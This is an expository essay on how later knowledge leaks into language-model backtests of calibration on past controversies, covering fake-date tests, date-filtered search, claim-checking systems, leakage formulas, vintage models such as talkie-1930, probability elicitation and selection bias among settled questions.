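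In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested for leakage without having to know what a leak-free forecast would be. They gave a model US interest rate, growth and inflation figures for a real date, such as May 2005, and told it to ignore everything else after May 2002 and forecast the interest rate a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same figures but the date February 2030. Because the figures were the same, a model that followed the instructions should produce the same distribution of forecasts in both cases. They ran each version 100 times for 80 quarterly dates on three open models, forecasting growth and inflation as well, and none of the models passed.

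A model could fail the test without any leak of later information, for example if it treats certain years differently regardless of the information it has about them. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by setting the cutoff close to the models' release and moving the forecast date as far as 2035, and they mostly found much smaller differences. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, because the same later information could leak into both forecasts.

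That makes the test a poor fit for continental drift. The interest rate in 2006 and the rate in 2031 are separate facts, but the continents move whichever date the prompt gives. A model that relied on modern geology could give the same high probability for both dates and pass.

Crane and colleagues, in work published by the US Federal Reserve, studied a less obvious kind of leakage. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it later. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked for the first estimates for 1980 to 2019, its answers resembled a mix of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure, even though the revised figure did not exist when the first estimate was published. Similarly, a model asked to describe the evidence for continental drift available in 1940 might describe it as later geologists reassessed it.

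Crane and colleagues then told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question. Its errors still leaned towards the part of the next quarter's growth that professional forecasters had not expected. This pattern appeared only after they controlled for recent and expected growth, so they call the evidence suggestive. In a separate exercise, telling the model to forecast without later information reduced its accuracy surprisingly little.

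Historians have a related problem with anachronism. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested models on topics that people understood differently a century ago, such as beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus. Expert readers judged GPT-4o's answers plausible for a writer in 1914 in 64% of cases. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o mini on about 200 period passages raised its rate from 48% to 80%.

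The readers found these judgments difficult, so Underwood and colleagues also showed experts four unlabelled passages and asked which one came from a real period source. The experts picked the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30% and GPT-4o's 10%. Some models' passages also revealed a modern viewpoint by remarking that something was "not yet known" in 1914. A model that can't imitate the style of 1914 is probably still using later knowledge, but a convincing style doesn't show that a model weighs evidence as someone in 1914 would.

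Deleting the knowledge from the model is not an easy substitute. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) notes that methods for making a model forget are designed to erase material permanently, while a backtest has to suppress different knowledge for each date it simulates. It also cites evidence that models tend to leak more about events they recall better.

### Limiting what the model can look up

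A tester may want to supply the evidence of the time through a search engine that returns only pages from before the as-of date. The date filters on ordinary search engines are not reliable enough for this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions, with roughly 100 pages collected for each. At least one page contained major later information for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

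The leaks came in four ways:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article had a "related" box about a missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages state the wrong date. One that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- An omission can reveal the answer. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war made it clear that there had been none by 2024.

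El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of these leaks by having a model forecast 93 questions that resolved after its training cutoff. When it saw only pages that didn't leak the answer, its Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With pages that leaked strongly, its score was about 0.11. A tester who trusted the date filter could have mistaken a model with almost no forecasting skill for a very good one. The percentages are approximate because a language model graded the leaks, and it matched human graders exactly on only 76% of a sample.

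Even if every page has the right date, search results can hint at the later answer, because the search engine ranks old pages using what people came to care about later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search for "wuhan", limited to dates before December 2018, that prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Similarly, a search for geology papers from before 1940 might put Wegener at the top because he turned out to be right.

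Discarding pages that mention later events can also make the model look better than it is, because the earlier version of a page might have contained evidence for the wrong answer. *Pitfalls* suggests keeping dated copies of web pages and ranking them with simple word counts or older software.

For controversies from before the web, a tester would need an archive of dated books and journals, since almost everything online about them dates from later. The filters also did worse with older dates, as later information appeared on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 but only 27% for those from 2025. A fixed archive would keep out updated pages and stray links, though someone would still have to choose what goes into it. Even with a good archive, a modern model would already have trained on the answer.

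### Checking each claim in the reasoning

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces TimeSPEC, a system that tries to catch later knowledge from both the model and the search results. The model first searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A second step breaks the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the system searches again and writes a new version, which goes through the same check. The final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed.

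Zhang and colleagues also measure how much the leaked claims matter. They rerun the model with different combinations of claims visible, estimate how far each claim moves the forecast, and calculate

leakage share = (total weight of leaked claims) / (total weight of all claims)

If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is too recent, the leakage share is 60%. Counting claims equally would give 33% and understate the problem.

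The main experiment used 2,769 forecasting questions. The table gives the leakage share for the 1,942 that resolved before all three models' training cutoffs.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| With date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| With search and claim checks (TimeSPEC) | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Search made leakage 2.5 to 4.7 times worse, and the claim checks then cut it by 83% to 89%. Accuracy fell only slightly.

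On other tasks, the checks showed how much of a model's apparent skill came from leakage. Qwen was asked to forecast, as of December 2019, how shares would rank by their returns over the first months of the pandemic. When it could search, 73% of the reasoning behind its forecasts used information from after that date. TimeSPEC cut that to 12%, and the ranking score dropped from 0.72 to 0.61, where random ranking would get about 0.5. On 100 recent US Supreme Court cases, the score hardly changed because most of the useful evidence came from before the decisions.

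Zhang and colleagues treat "timeless truths" as claims that can never leak. That makes sense for arithmetic, but a checker might also count settled science, such as "smoking causes cancer", as timeless, and would then let the answer through.

Dating the claim properly wouldn't solve this either. The claim that continents move was public long before 1940, but nobody then had today's confidence in it. A model could cite only fossils and coastlines that Wegener knew about, pass every check, and still give a probability that reflects what geologists learned in the 1960s. The models Li and colleagues tested kept an advantage even when their reasoning appeared free of later knowledge, so this is more than a theoretical worry. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

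### Why scores alone can't measure leakage

If some leakage is unavoidable, a tester might try to measure it and correct the score. The usual check compares a model's performance on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, the tester suspects that it memorised the answers.

Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't distinguish knowledge of the outcome (leakage) from legitimate background knowledge (recency), which grows stale as events move further past the cutoff. Both can make a model look better on earlier questions. The third part of a score, in their division, is skill, which is what the tester wants to measure.

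They demonstrated this with five flagship models and questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models still failed the check because they did much better on the earlier half, relative to human forecasts, with differences in Brier score of up to 0.061.

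A larger test would measure a model's error on old questions more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much leakage had lowered that error. The measured error equals the error the model would have without leakage, minus the reduction from leakage. A measured Brier score of 0.15 could mean that there was no leakage, or that leakage lowered the score from 0.25. Zhang and Stadie prove that without further information, the reduction in this case could be anything from zero to 0.85, the distance to the worst possible score. For the same reason, similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage.

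### How a partial leak affects the score

Zhang and Stadie also model what leakage does to a single answer. Let h be the model's honest forecast and o the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. Leaked knowledge pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

p = (1 − w)h + wo

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for complete memorisation. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the Brier score shrinks to (1 − w)² times its honest value. The improvement is therefore

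inflation = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

If an honest model would give a true claim 30%, its Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 65% and the score falls to (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. This improvement of 0.3675 is 75% of the 0.49 the model would gain by memorising the answer completely. Even w = 0.3 gives 51% of the full improvement.

| Honest forecast for a true claim | Honest Brier score | Score with w = 0.3 | Score with w = 0.5 |
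|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.078 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.1225 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.397 | 0.2025 |

Surprising claims gain far more from the same pull than expected ones do. Zhang and Stadie conclude that leakage does the most damage when the outcome surprised people and the training text covered it heavily.

To test the formula, they planted leaks in one of two otherwise matched models. Both trained on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including news-style documents about forecasting questions, but only one model's documents stated the outcomes. The number of these documents varied from none to 64 per question. The two models scored about the same when there were none. With 64, the leak improved the Brier score by an average of 0.063, with a gain of 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

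The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for four of the five difficulty groups at 16 documents and three of the five at 64. It overestimated leakage most in the hardest group, where the pull dropped to about 0.16. So it may exaggerate leakage for the most surprising outcomes, though these still showed the largest effect.

### Two ways to measure it

Researchers can use a model's known training cutoff to separate leakage from recency. The model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, but its memory of outcomes has to stop at the cutoff, so a jump in error there measures leakage close to that date. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Li and colleagues had earlier found that two models' scores worsened sharply, each at its own cutoff, which fading background knowledge would not easily explain.

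This method needs an accurate cutoff date. *Pitfalls* reports that one version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the right date for a meeting in November once the prompt suggested a later cutoff, though it may have guessed. There can also be little training text about the last few months before a cutoff, which makes the jump smaller. The jump can also include side effects. In the planted-leak experiment, most of the leaked outcomes were "no", which taught the model to say "no" more often, and the jump was about twice the average leakage per question.

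The other method compares the model with a clean model, one that cannot know the outcomes. Suppose the first model's Brier score is 0.08 lower (better) on earlier questions than on later ones, and the clean model's is 0.05 lower on the same questions. The clean model's 0.05 can't come from remembering outcomes. If legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate in both models, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.03 of the first model's difference, and the tester adds 0.03 to that model's measured score on the earlier questions.

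The clean model doesn't have to be as good overall as the modern one, since the subtraction removes any constant difference in ability. But its performance has to change over time in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, a modern model appeared to have leakage of 0.055. With a better-matched comparison model, they found no significant leakage in that modern model or in four other flagships. These tests could easily have missed leakage below about 0.05 to 0.10, so the models may still have some.

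### Why famous controversies are the hard case

Continental drift meets both conditions for heavy leakage. Its success would have surprised most geologists in 1940, and modern texts discuss it extensively. Suppose a model without leakage would have given it 10% on the evidence of the time. With w = 0.5, leakage raises this to 55%, which looks more like the view of an unusually open-minded geologist than a memorised answer. The Brier score improves from 0.81 to about 0.20. Even the weaker pull of 0.16 from the planted-leak experiment would improve the score by 0.24.

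Leakage inflates a model's score most when the side that fewer experts favoured won. Those are also the cases where a high probability for the winning side looks most impressive. When the side that most experts favoured won, a model that didn't know the outcome would already have scored well, so leakage could add little.

Leakage can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, but would get only 60 right without remembering any outcomes. If it remembers the outcomes of 50 questions and answers those correctly, then gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 80 out of 100. Its overconfidence appears to be 10 percentage points when it is really 30. People who relied on that result for open questions, where there is no outcome to remember, would trust the model too much.

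The known-cutoff method is almost useless for these cases. It compares questions that resolved shortly before the cutoff with questions that resolved shortly after, but geologists settled continental drift more than half a century before any modern model's cutoff. A tester could look for controversies that ended around the cutoff but would find few. Most scientific disputes also end gradually, so leaked knowledge would build up over years and leave no clear jump to measure. Mathematical conjectures are an exception, since their proofs can be dated.

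Comparing the modern model with a clean one is more promising, but for old disputes the clean model has to be a vintage model, trained only on text from before the as-of date. The method also needs questions that resolved after the modern model's cutoff, so that the tester can measure the two models' difference in general ability and subtract it. Old controversies supply no such questions. If the modern model scored 0.12 on old controversies and the vintage model 0.20, the gap of 0.08 could come from the modern model's memory, its better reasoning or both.

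## Models trained only on older text

A vintage model can't have learned how a controversy ended if all of its training text predates the ending. But developers have to train it from scratch, on far less text than companies use for current models. The main example is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call it the largest vintage model they know of. They hoped to release one about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in summer 2026, but no larger talkie appears to have come out by early December.

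A tester who used talkie for continental drift would have to move the as-of date from 1940 back to the end of 1930. The model would then lack ten years of evidence, which makes the question harder but doesn't invalidate the test.

### From printed pages to a model that answers questions

Levine and colleagues collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used only works published by the end of 1930, because American copyright on those has expired.

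Library catalogues don't always record the date a model's builders need. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Its builders relied on each source's main catalogue date, which for a journal can be the year the series began. A report on American mineral resources therefore passed the date check because its series started in 1882, even though it described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An early version of TypewriterLM could also explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

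Old Chinese books are harder to date because the open collections give no publication years. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then had a modern language model date most of the books from their titles, catalogue entries and first 160 characters, and deleted passages that mentioned later people or reigns. A search for clues that the cleaning rules had not used still found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic and at least four books from after 1840.

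The next step is transcription, since everything from 1930 exists on paper. Conventional text-recognition software garbles old print. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on its output performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcripts of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software built on modern AI models is more accurate, but the team found that it tends to insert modern facts, so a careless builder could introduce leakage even when the original page is old.

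Builders also have to remove modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps. Levine and colleagues wrote a filter that drops documents containing word sequences typical of later writing, but it missed some. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists New Deal laws. It also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Documents that mention the division of Germany may contain other news from the late 1940s, including scientific news.

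The model is then trained like any other language model, to predict the next token. To measure how much using old text weakens a model, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of compute, but on web pages. Talkie scored lower on average on standard benchmarks. Removing questions that nobody could have understood in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. The team suspects that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

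At this point the model can only continue a text. To make it answer questions, builders train it further on example exchanges, usually written by modern people or AI models. Levine and colleagues made their first set of examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies and trained talkie towards the ones it rated higher, which raised the average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The team acknowledges that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after the process.

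TypewriterLM used a stricter rule, under which every word in a training answer had to come from the historical passage behind it, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and TypewriterLM learned from those to write questions for about 288,000 more. Modern models still helped choose which question-and-answer pairs to keep. On an instruction-following test, the version trained on the larger set did about as well as talkie on three of four measures, so strict rules about wording need not make a model much less usable.

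### Yearly models built for finance

Researchers in finance need clean cutoffs too, because a model that has learned about a crash from its training text will appear to have predicted it. They usually want recent cutoffs, for which there is much more text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything from 2016.

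Their fine-tuning is less well protected from later information. A modern Llama model wrote thousands of training answers for each year, such as assessments of how a news headline might affect a share price. Yan and colleagues limited each example to information public at the time, but the Llama model had probably been trained on text about what happened next. Any hindsight in its answers would pass to the model fine-tuned on them.

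*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The researchers had GPT-4.1 screen existing conversations for mentions of anything created, or that first became important, after 1999, and kept only those it passed with the highest possible confidence. This should remove most later facts, but some of the remaining examples came from GPT-3, so the models still learned from a modern AI how to answer.

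The largest yearly series of models comes from Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained one model on a trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a copy after each year's text.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 1 billion | 1.3 billion characters |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
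| Ranke-4B | several, 1913–1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | yearly, 1999–2024 | 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens |
| DatedGPT | yearly, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens per model |
| Kelly and colleagues' larger model | yearly, 2013–2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens |

Ranke-4B, made by a team of economic historians, is the most convenient for old controversies because a tester can choose between training cutoffs. The finance models have cutoffs decades too late for testing continental drift. They could help with disputes that ended in the past 25 years, but the tester would need ones that have been clearly settled.

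### Checking the cutoff

One way to check a model's cutoff is to measure the probability it gives to the words in descriptions of later events. Levine and colleagues did this for Talkie with nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times*. The probability fell after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Yan and colleagues saw a similar fall for business headlines after each DatedGPT cutoff, which they take as confirmation that the model had no exposure to later events.

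Liu's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. On a Chinese chronicle, Lüshi-1840's surprise relative to a modern model was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the ratio rose almost steadily from the 1770s, with no jump at 1840. Liu attributes the early start of this rise to court records that dominate the later part of the training text and end in 1820. The measure tracked how well the sources covered each year and did not reveal the later material that Liu already knew was in the training text. A few stray documents barely change an average over thousands of events, but one of them could still ruin a backtest by giving the answer to a test question.

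TypewriterLM's builders therefore added a recall test. They took 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and used all of them to measure surprise. For recall, they kept the 1,744 events whose descriptions didn't reveal a year and that a modern Gemini model could explain and date correctly. They asked each vintage model what each event was and when it happened. The strict score required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score required only the detail.

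| Model | Events before the cutoff: strict | Relaxed | Events after the cutoff: strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger fine-tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The models failed on most events from before their cutoffs, so their excellent figures for later events may understate how much later text leaked into their training. TypewriterLM gave a correct detail for only 20.3% of events before its cutoff, so it would probably miss most leaked events as well. If leaked events were as easy to recall as the others, its training text would cover about 3% of later events (0.6/20.3), and talkie's about 1.7%. These estimates are rough. The relaxed rule counts lucky guesses as leaks, which pushes the estimates up, but leaked events probably appear in few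 documents and are harder to recall, which pushes them down.

He et al. ran a narrower check, asking each ChronoGPT-Instruct model to complete lists of American presidents. None gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff, but the check covers only six elections, and many of the models answered "George W." almost regardless of the year.

For a controversy backtest, a tester would learn more from searching the training text for the controversy itself than from either kind of average. For continental drift, the tester could look for "plate tectonics" and "sea-floor spreading", terms that geologists began using in the 1960s. This only works if the model's builders release their text or let others search it. The search would also miss a modern editor's footnote that calls Wegener correct without using those terms.

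### Getting a probability from the model

A tester can compare how likely the model finds two competing statements, or ask it to state a number. For the first method, let L be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token in a statement. The probability for statement A against statement B is

p(A) = e^L(A) / (e^L(A) + e^L(B))

Suppose A is the statement that the continents have moved, and B is that they have always been where they are now. Each has ten tokens, with L(A) = −20 and L(B) = −22. The formula gives A 88%. Testers often use the average per token instead, so that longer statements aren't penalized for their length. The averages here are −2.0 and −2.2, which give A only 55%. The result changes even though the model and the sentences are the same, so the tester has to choose the formula before seeing any results.

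Wording can matter even more. If A contains a word that writers in 1930 rarely used, L(A) might fall to −23. A's probability would then drop from 88% to 27% by the first formula, even though the evidence is the same. A tester who describes the winning theory in today's terms would make a vintage model look more sceptical than it is.

*Chronologic*, whose 866 questions come from texts of 1831 to 1930, contains evidence that style has this effect. Some of its tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the period's own answer and to several wrong or anachronistic answers.

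| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, before chat training | 0.1574 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie-1930, chat version | 0.1593 | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin | 0.1627 | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

Talkie had the best score of the seven models tested this way, including one with 72 billion parameters. Some modern models did worse than random guessing on the longer answers because they assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers in modern prose than to right answers in old prose. Part of talkie's lead therefore comes from its familiarity with older prose. The Brier scores are also close together, and they can't be compared with the 0.25 baseline for yes-or-no questions because these questions offer several options.

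The order reversed when models wrote their own answers. Talkie's chat version scored 22.6% on knowledge and inference and 6.3% on filling gaps, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% and 93.0%. A tester who chose a model by its written answers would pick the modern one, but good answers show only that a model can produce something suitable. *Chronologic* notes that they don't establish whether it can give a well-calibrated probability for a passage somebody else supplies.

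Likelihood has another problem that better wording can't fix. A model trained only to continue text estimates what someone would write next. Most geologists writing about the continents in 1930 rejected drift, so the model may give continental drift a low probability even if its training text contains good evidence for it.

Asking a direct question and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids most problems with length and style. The model may favour one of the words, so the tester should also ask the opposite question. If the model gives "yes" 70% when asked whether the continents have moved and 60% when asked whether they have stayed in place, the two answers imply 70% and 40% for movement, which average 55%. The 30-point gap is a sign that neither answer is reliable.

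Testers can also correct the raw probabilities. In one example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a language model's raw phrase probabilities favoured one state almost exclusively, while an independent reference model favoured another. A correction learned on separate data removed much of the difference.

A common correction is Platt scaling, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies to forecasts:

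corrected p = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, σ converts back to a probability, and a and b come from earlier questions with known answers. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a 90% forecast, which has odds of 9 to 1, is corrected to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. According to the same work, its historical results may look too good because forecasts on one question helped set the correction for other forecasts on that question. A model in that work was also overconfident on questions from one source and underconfident on those from another, so a correction learned from scientific disputes might make legal answers worse.

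The other method is to ask the model for a probability. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains that researchers usually read the number from the reply, taking 0.2 from "I estimate a 20% chance". This method asks for a judgement about the claim itself and depends less on how common the claim's wording was. But few writers before 1931 put percentages on scientific theories, so a vintage model has few examples to learn from. If talkie's chat version gives a plausible 70%, it may have learned to do this from Claude during fine-tuning.

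The modern judge could affect talkie's opinion as well as the number it states. Claude rated talkie's replies for how well they followed instructions, but Claude was also trained on text that shows which old theories succeeded. If its ratings slightly favoured replies that turned out to be right, training would push talkie towards the modern answer without adding any modern documents. Nobody seems to have measured this. Chat training did change talkie's probabilities, since its accuracy on *Chronologic*'s knowledge and inference questions fell from 44.0% to 25.1% when scored by likelihood. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as the judges in future. Until then, it seems best to use the version without chat training for likelihoods and to report stated numbers separately.

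### Clean but weak

Vintage models are much less capable than the models whose confidence people want to check. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to an everyday description, talkie scored 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%, and random guessing would get 25%. Some of the difference is due to language. When TypewriterLM's builders rewrote a set of the questions in older prose, talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B scored 54.0%, although Qwen3-4B is far stronger on the original version.

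Kelly and colleagues argue that a clean cutoff requires giving up very little ability, and that the remaining gap is mainly due to scale. Their larger model averaged 58.1% on seven benchmarks, against 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size but has no such cutoff. It came close to Gemma on everyday physical reasoning but scored only 54.4% on a set of easy school science questions, against Gemma's 81.8%. Science questions are closer to the questions in a controversy backtest, so "very little" seems too optimistic here.

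A weak model's calibration may not predict a strong one's. Talkie could look well calibrated because it can't tell good arguments from bad and so keeps its probabilities near 50%. A frontier model would move further from 50%, which could make it more accurate or more overconfident. It has also been fine-tuned differently, and talkie's results show that fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities considerably.

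The vintage model's training text may also contain less evidence than scientists had at the time. Harvard's library supplied nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text, and papers from the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, made up 0.13%. Both TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly on English. Wegener first proposed continental drift in German, so TypewriterLM's training text may include almost nothing about it. The tester could put translated papers in the prompt, but TypewriterLM can process only 8,192 tokens at once, or roughly 6,000 words.

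More text would help. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Evans suggests a model may need 50 trillion words, nearly 200 times what talkie had if a word is counted as roughly one token. Evans also points out that much of the missing text is casual writing, such as social media posts, which may matter little for science.

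Evans proposes making up for the shortage of old text with synthetic text, produced by a model that rewrites real documents in different words and a different order but keeps the content. To keep modern knowledge out, developers would train a weak model on clean text from, say, 1900, then have it write the variations for a better 1900 model. The better model would get more practice with the language but no new evidence. The weak model's misunderstandings would also spread through the new text, and if it reproduced popular opinions more reliably than unusual ones, minority theories could become even rarer.

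To save money, Evans suggests training a model on text in date order and splitting it into two branches at the cutoff. One branch trains on the older text again, while the other continues with later text. Kelly and colleagues train their series in a similar way, but they save the model each year and give the older branch no extra training. The saving is large for a cutoff of 2021, because the branches share most of their training, but small for 1930, because nearly all the text a modern model needs comes later.

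### What testers can learn from weaker models

Builders can train models of several sizes on the same old text and see whether calibration on past controversies improves with size. Steady improvement would be some reason to expect better calibration from a larger model, though not from one with very different fine-tuning. Existing results don't separate the effect of model size from other causes well. Kelly and colleagues' average rose from 53.8% to 58.1% between their smaller and larger models, but the larger one was also trained on about six times as much text. Levine and colleagues want to measure how forecasts get worse as events move further past the cutoff, which would help a tester compare disputes that lasted five years with disputes that lasted fifty.

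A tester can also keep the same model and compare ways of using it. For example, one prompt might ask for the strongest argument on each side before a probability, and another might ask for the probability alone. The model has the same knowledge both times, so a consistent difference in Brier scores comes from the method. This suits Shulman's plan to find rules of reasoning that work. However, the best method for talkie might be useless or unnecessary for a frontier model. A method that draws out more of talkie's leaked knowledge would also have an unfair advantage.

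Testers can also change only the training text. Liu trained three small models in the same way on text ending at different dates, and each took about four hours to train on a single high-end chip. When Liu extended the text past 1840 with later court records, the surprise ratio for later events fell from 1.33 to 1.16. A similar pair of English models, one trained with geology texts from after the 1960s and one without, would show how far later text shifts the probability the models assign to continental drift. Testers could use that result, along with the clean model as a control for leakage, to judge how much to distrust a modern model's score.

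He and colleagues use their clean models to set a lower limit on forecasting ability. A portfolio built on ChronoGPT-Instruct's reading of the news had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, of 0.95. One built on a comparison model with no clean cutoff reached 1.76. The researchers conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictability is real, and that the rest could come from leakage or from the other model being better. The same reasoning works for accuracy on old controversies, because a stronger model with the same information should usually do at least as well. It doesn't work for calibration, because a stronger model can be right more often and still be more overconfident.

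## Which questions enter the test, and how many are independent

Even with a clean model, the choice of questions can spoil a backtest. A tester can grade only disputes that ended, and will probably think of the famous ones first. Several questions may also depend on the same discovery, so fifty answers may provide no more information than fifteen or twenty unrelated ones.

### Only settled questions get a grade

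Suppose a model takes a side on each of 100 contested questions, always with 70% confidence, and is right on 70 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Experts later settle 80% of the questions it got right, but only 40% of those it got wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 56 | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Still open | 14 | 18 | 32 | 44% |
| All questions | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |

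On the 68 questions the tester can grade, the model looks underconfident by 12 percentage points, and the tester might tell people that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On the 32 questions that are still open, it is overconfident by 26 points. Its Brier score is 0.16 on the settled questions and 0.315 on the open ones, where answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

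The distortion depends on how the two settlement rates compare:

odds of being right on a settled question = overall odds × (rate when right / rate when wrong)

The model answers 70% of all the questions correctly, which is odds of 7 to 3. Experts settled 80% of the questions it answers correctly and 40% of those it answers incorrectly. This doubles the odds to 14 to 3, so its expected accuracy on the test is 82%. If experts had settled 10% of both groups, the test would have been much smaller, but the model's expected accuracy would still have been 70%.

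The two rates are likely to differ. When the early evidence points the right way, similar evidence often follows and settles the dispute. When it points the wrong way, researchers first have to find out why it misled them. But sometimes wrong answers come to light sooner. In mathematics, a single counterexample can quickly disprove a conjecture, while a true conjecture may go unproved for centuries. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) mentions the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a mathematician and an AI model produced in July 2026. A model that had favoured the conjecture would have been marked wrong at once. If the two rates in the example were swapped, the model would be right on 28 of 52 settled questions, or 54%, and would look overconfident.

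Settled questions may also be easier than the rest. AI has solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of these were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Notable exceptions include the unit distance conjecture.

Doctors have the same difficulty with screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which establishes whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above some threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. Evaluating the test only on men who had a biopsy makes it look better at catching cancer than it is, and worse at clearing healthy men.

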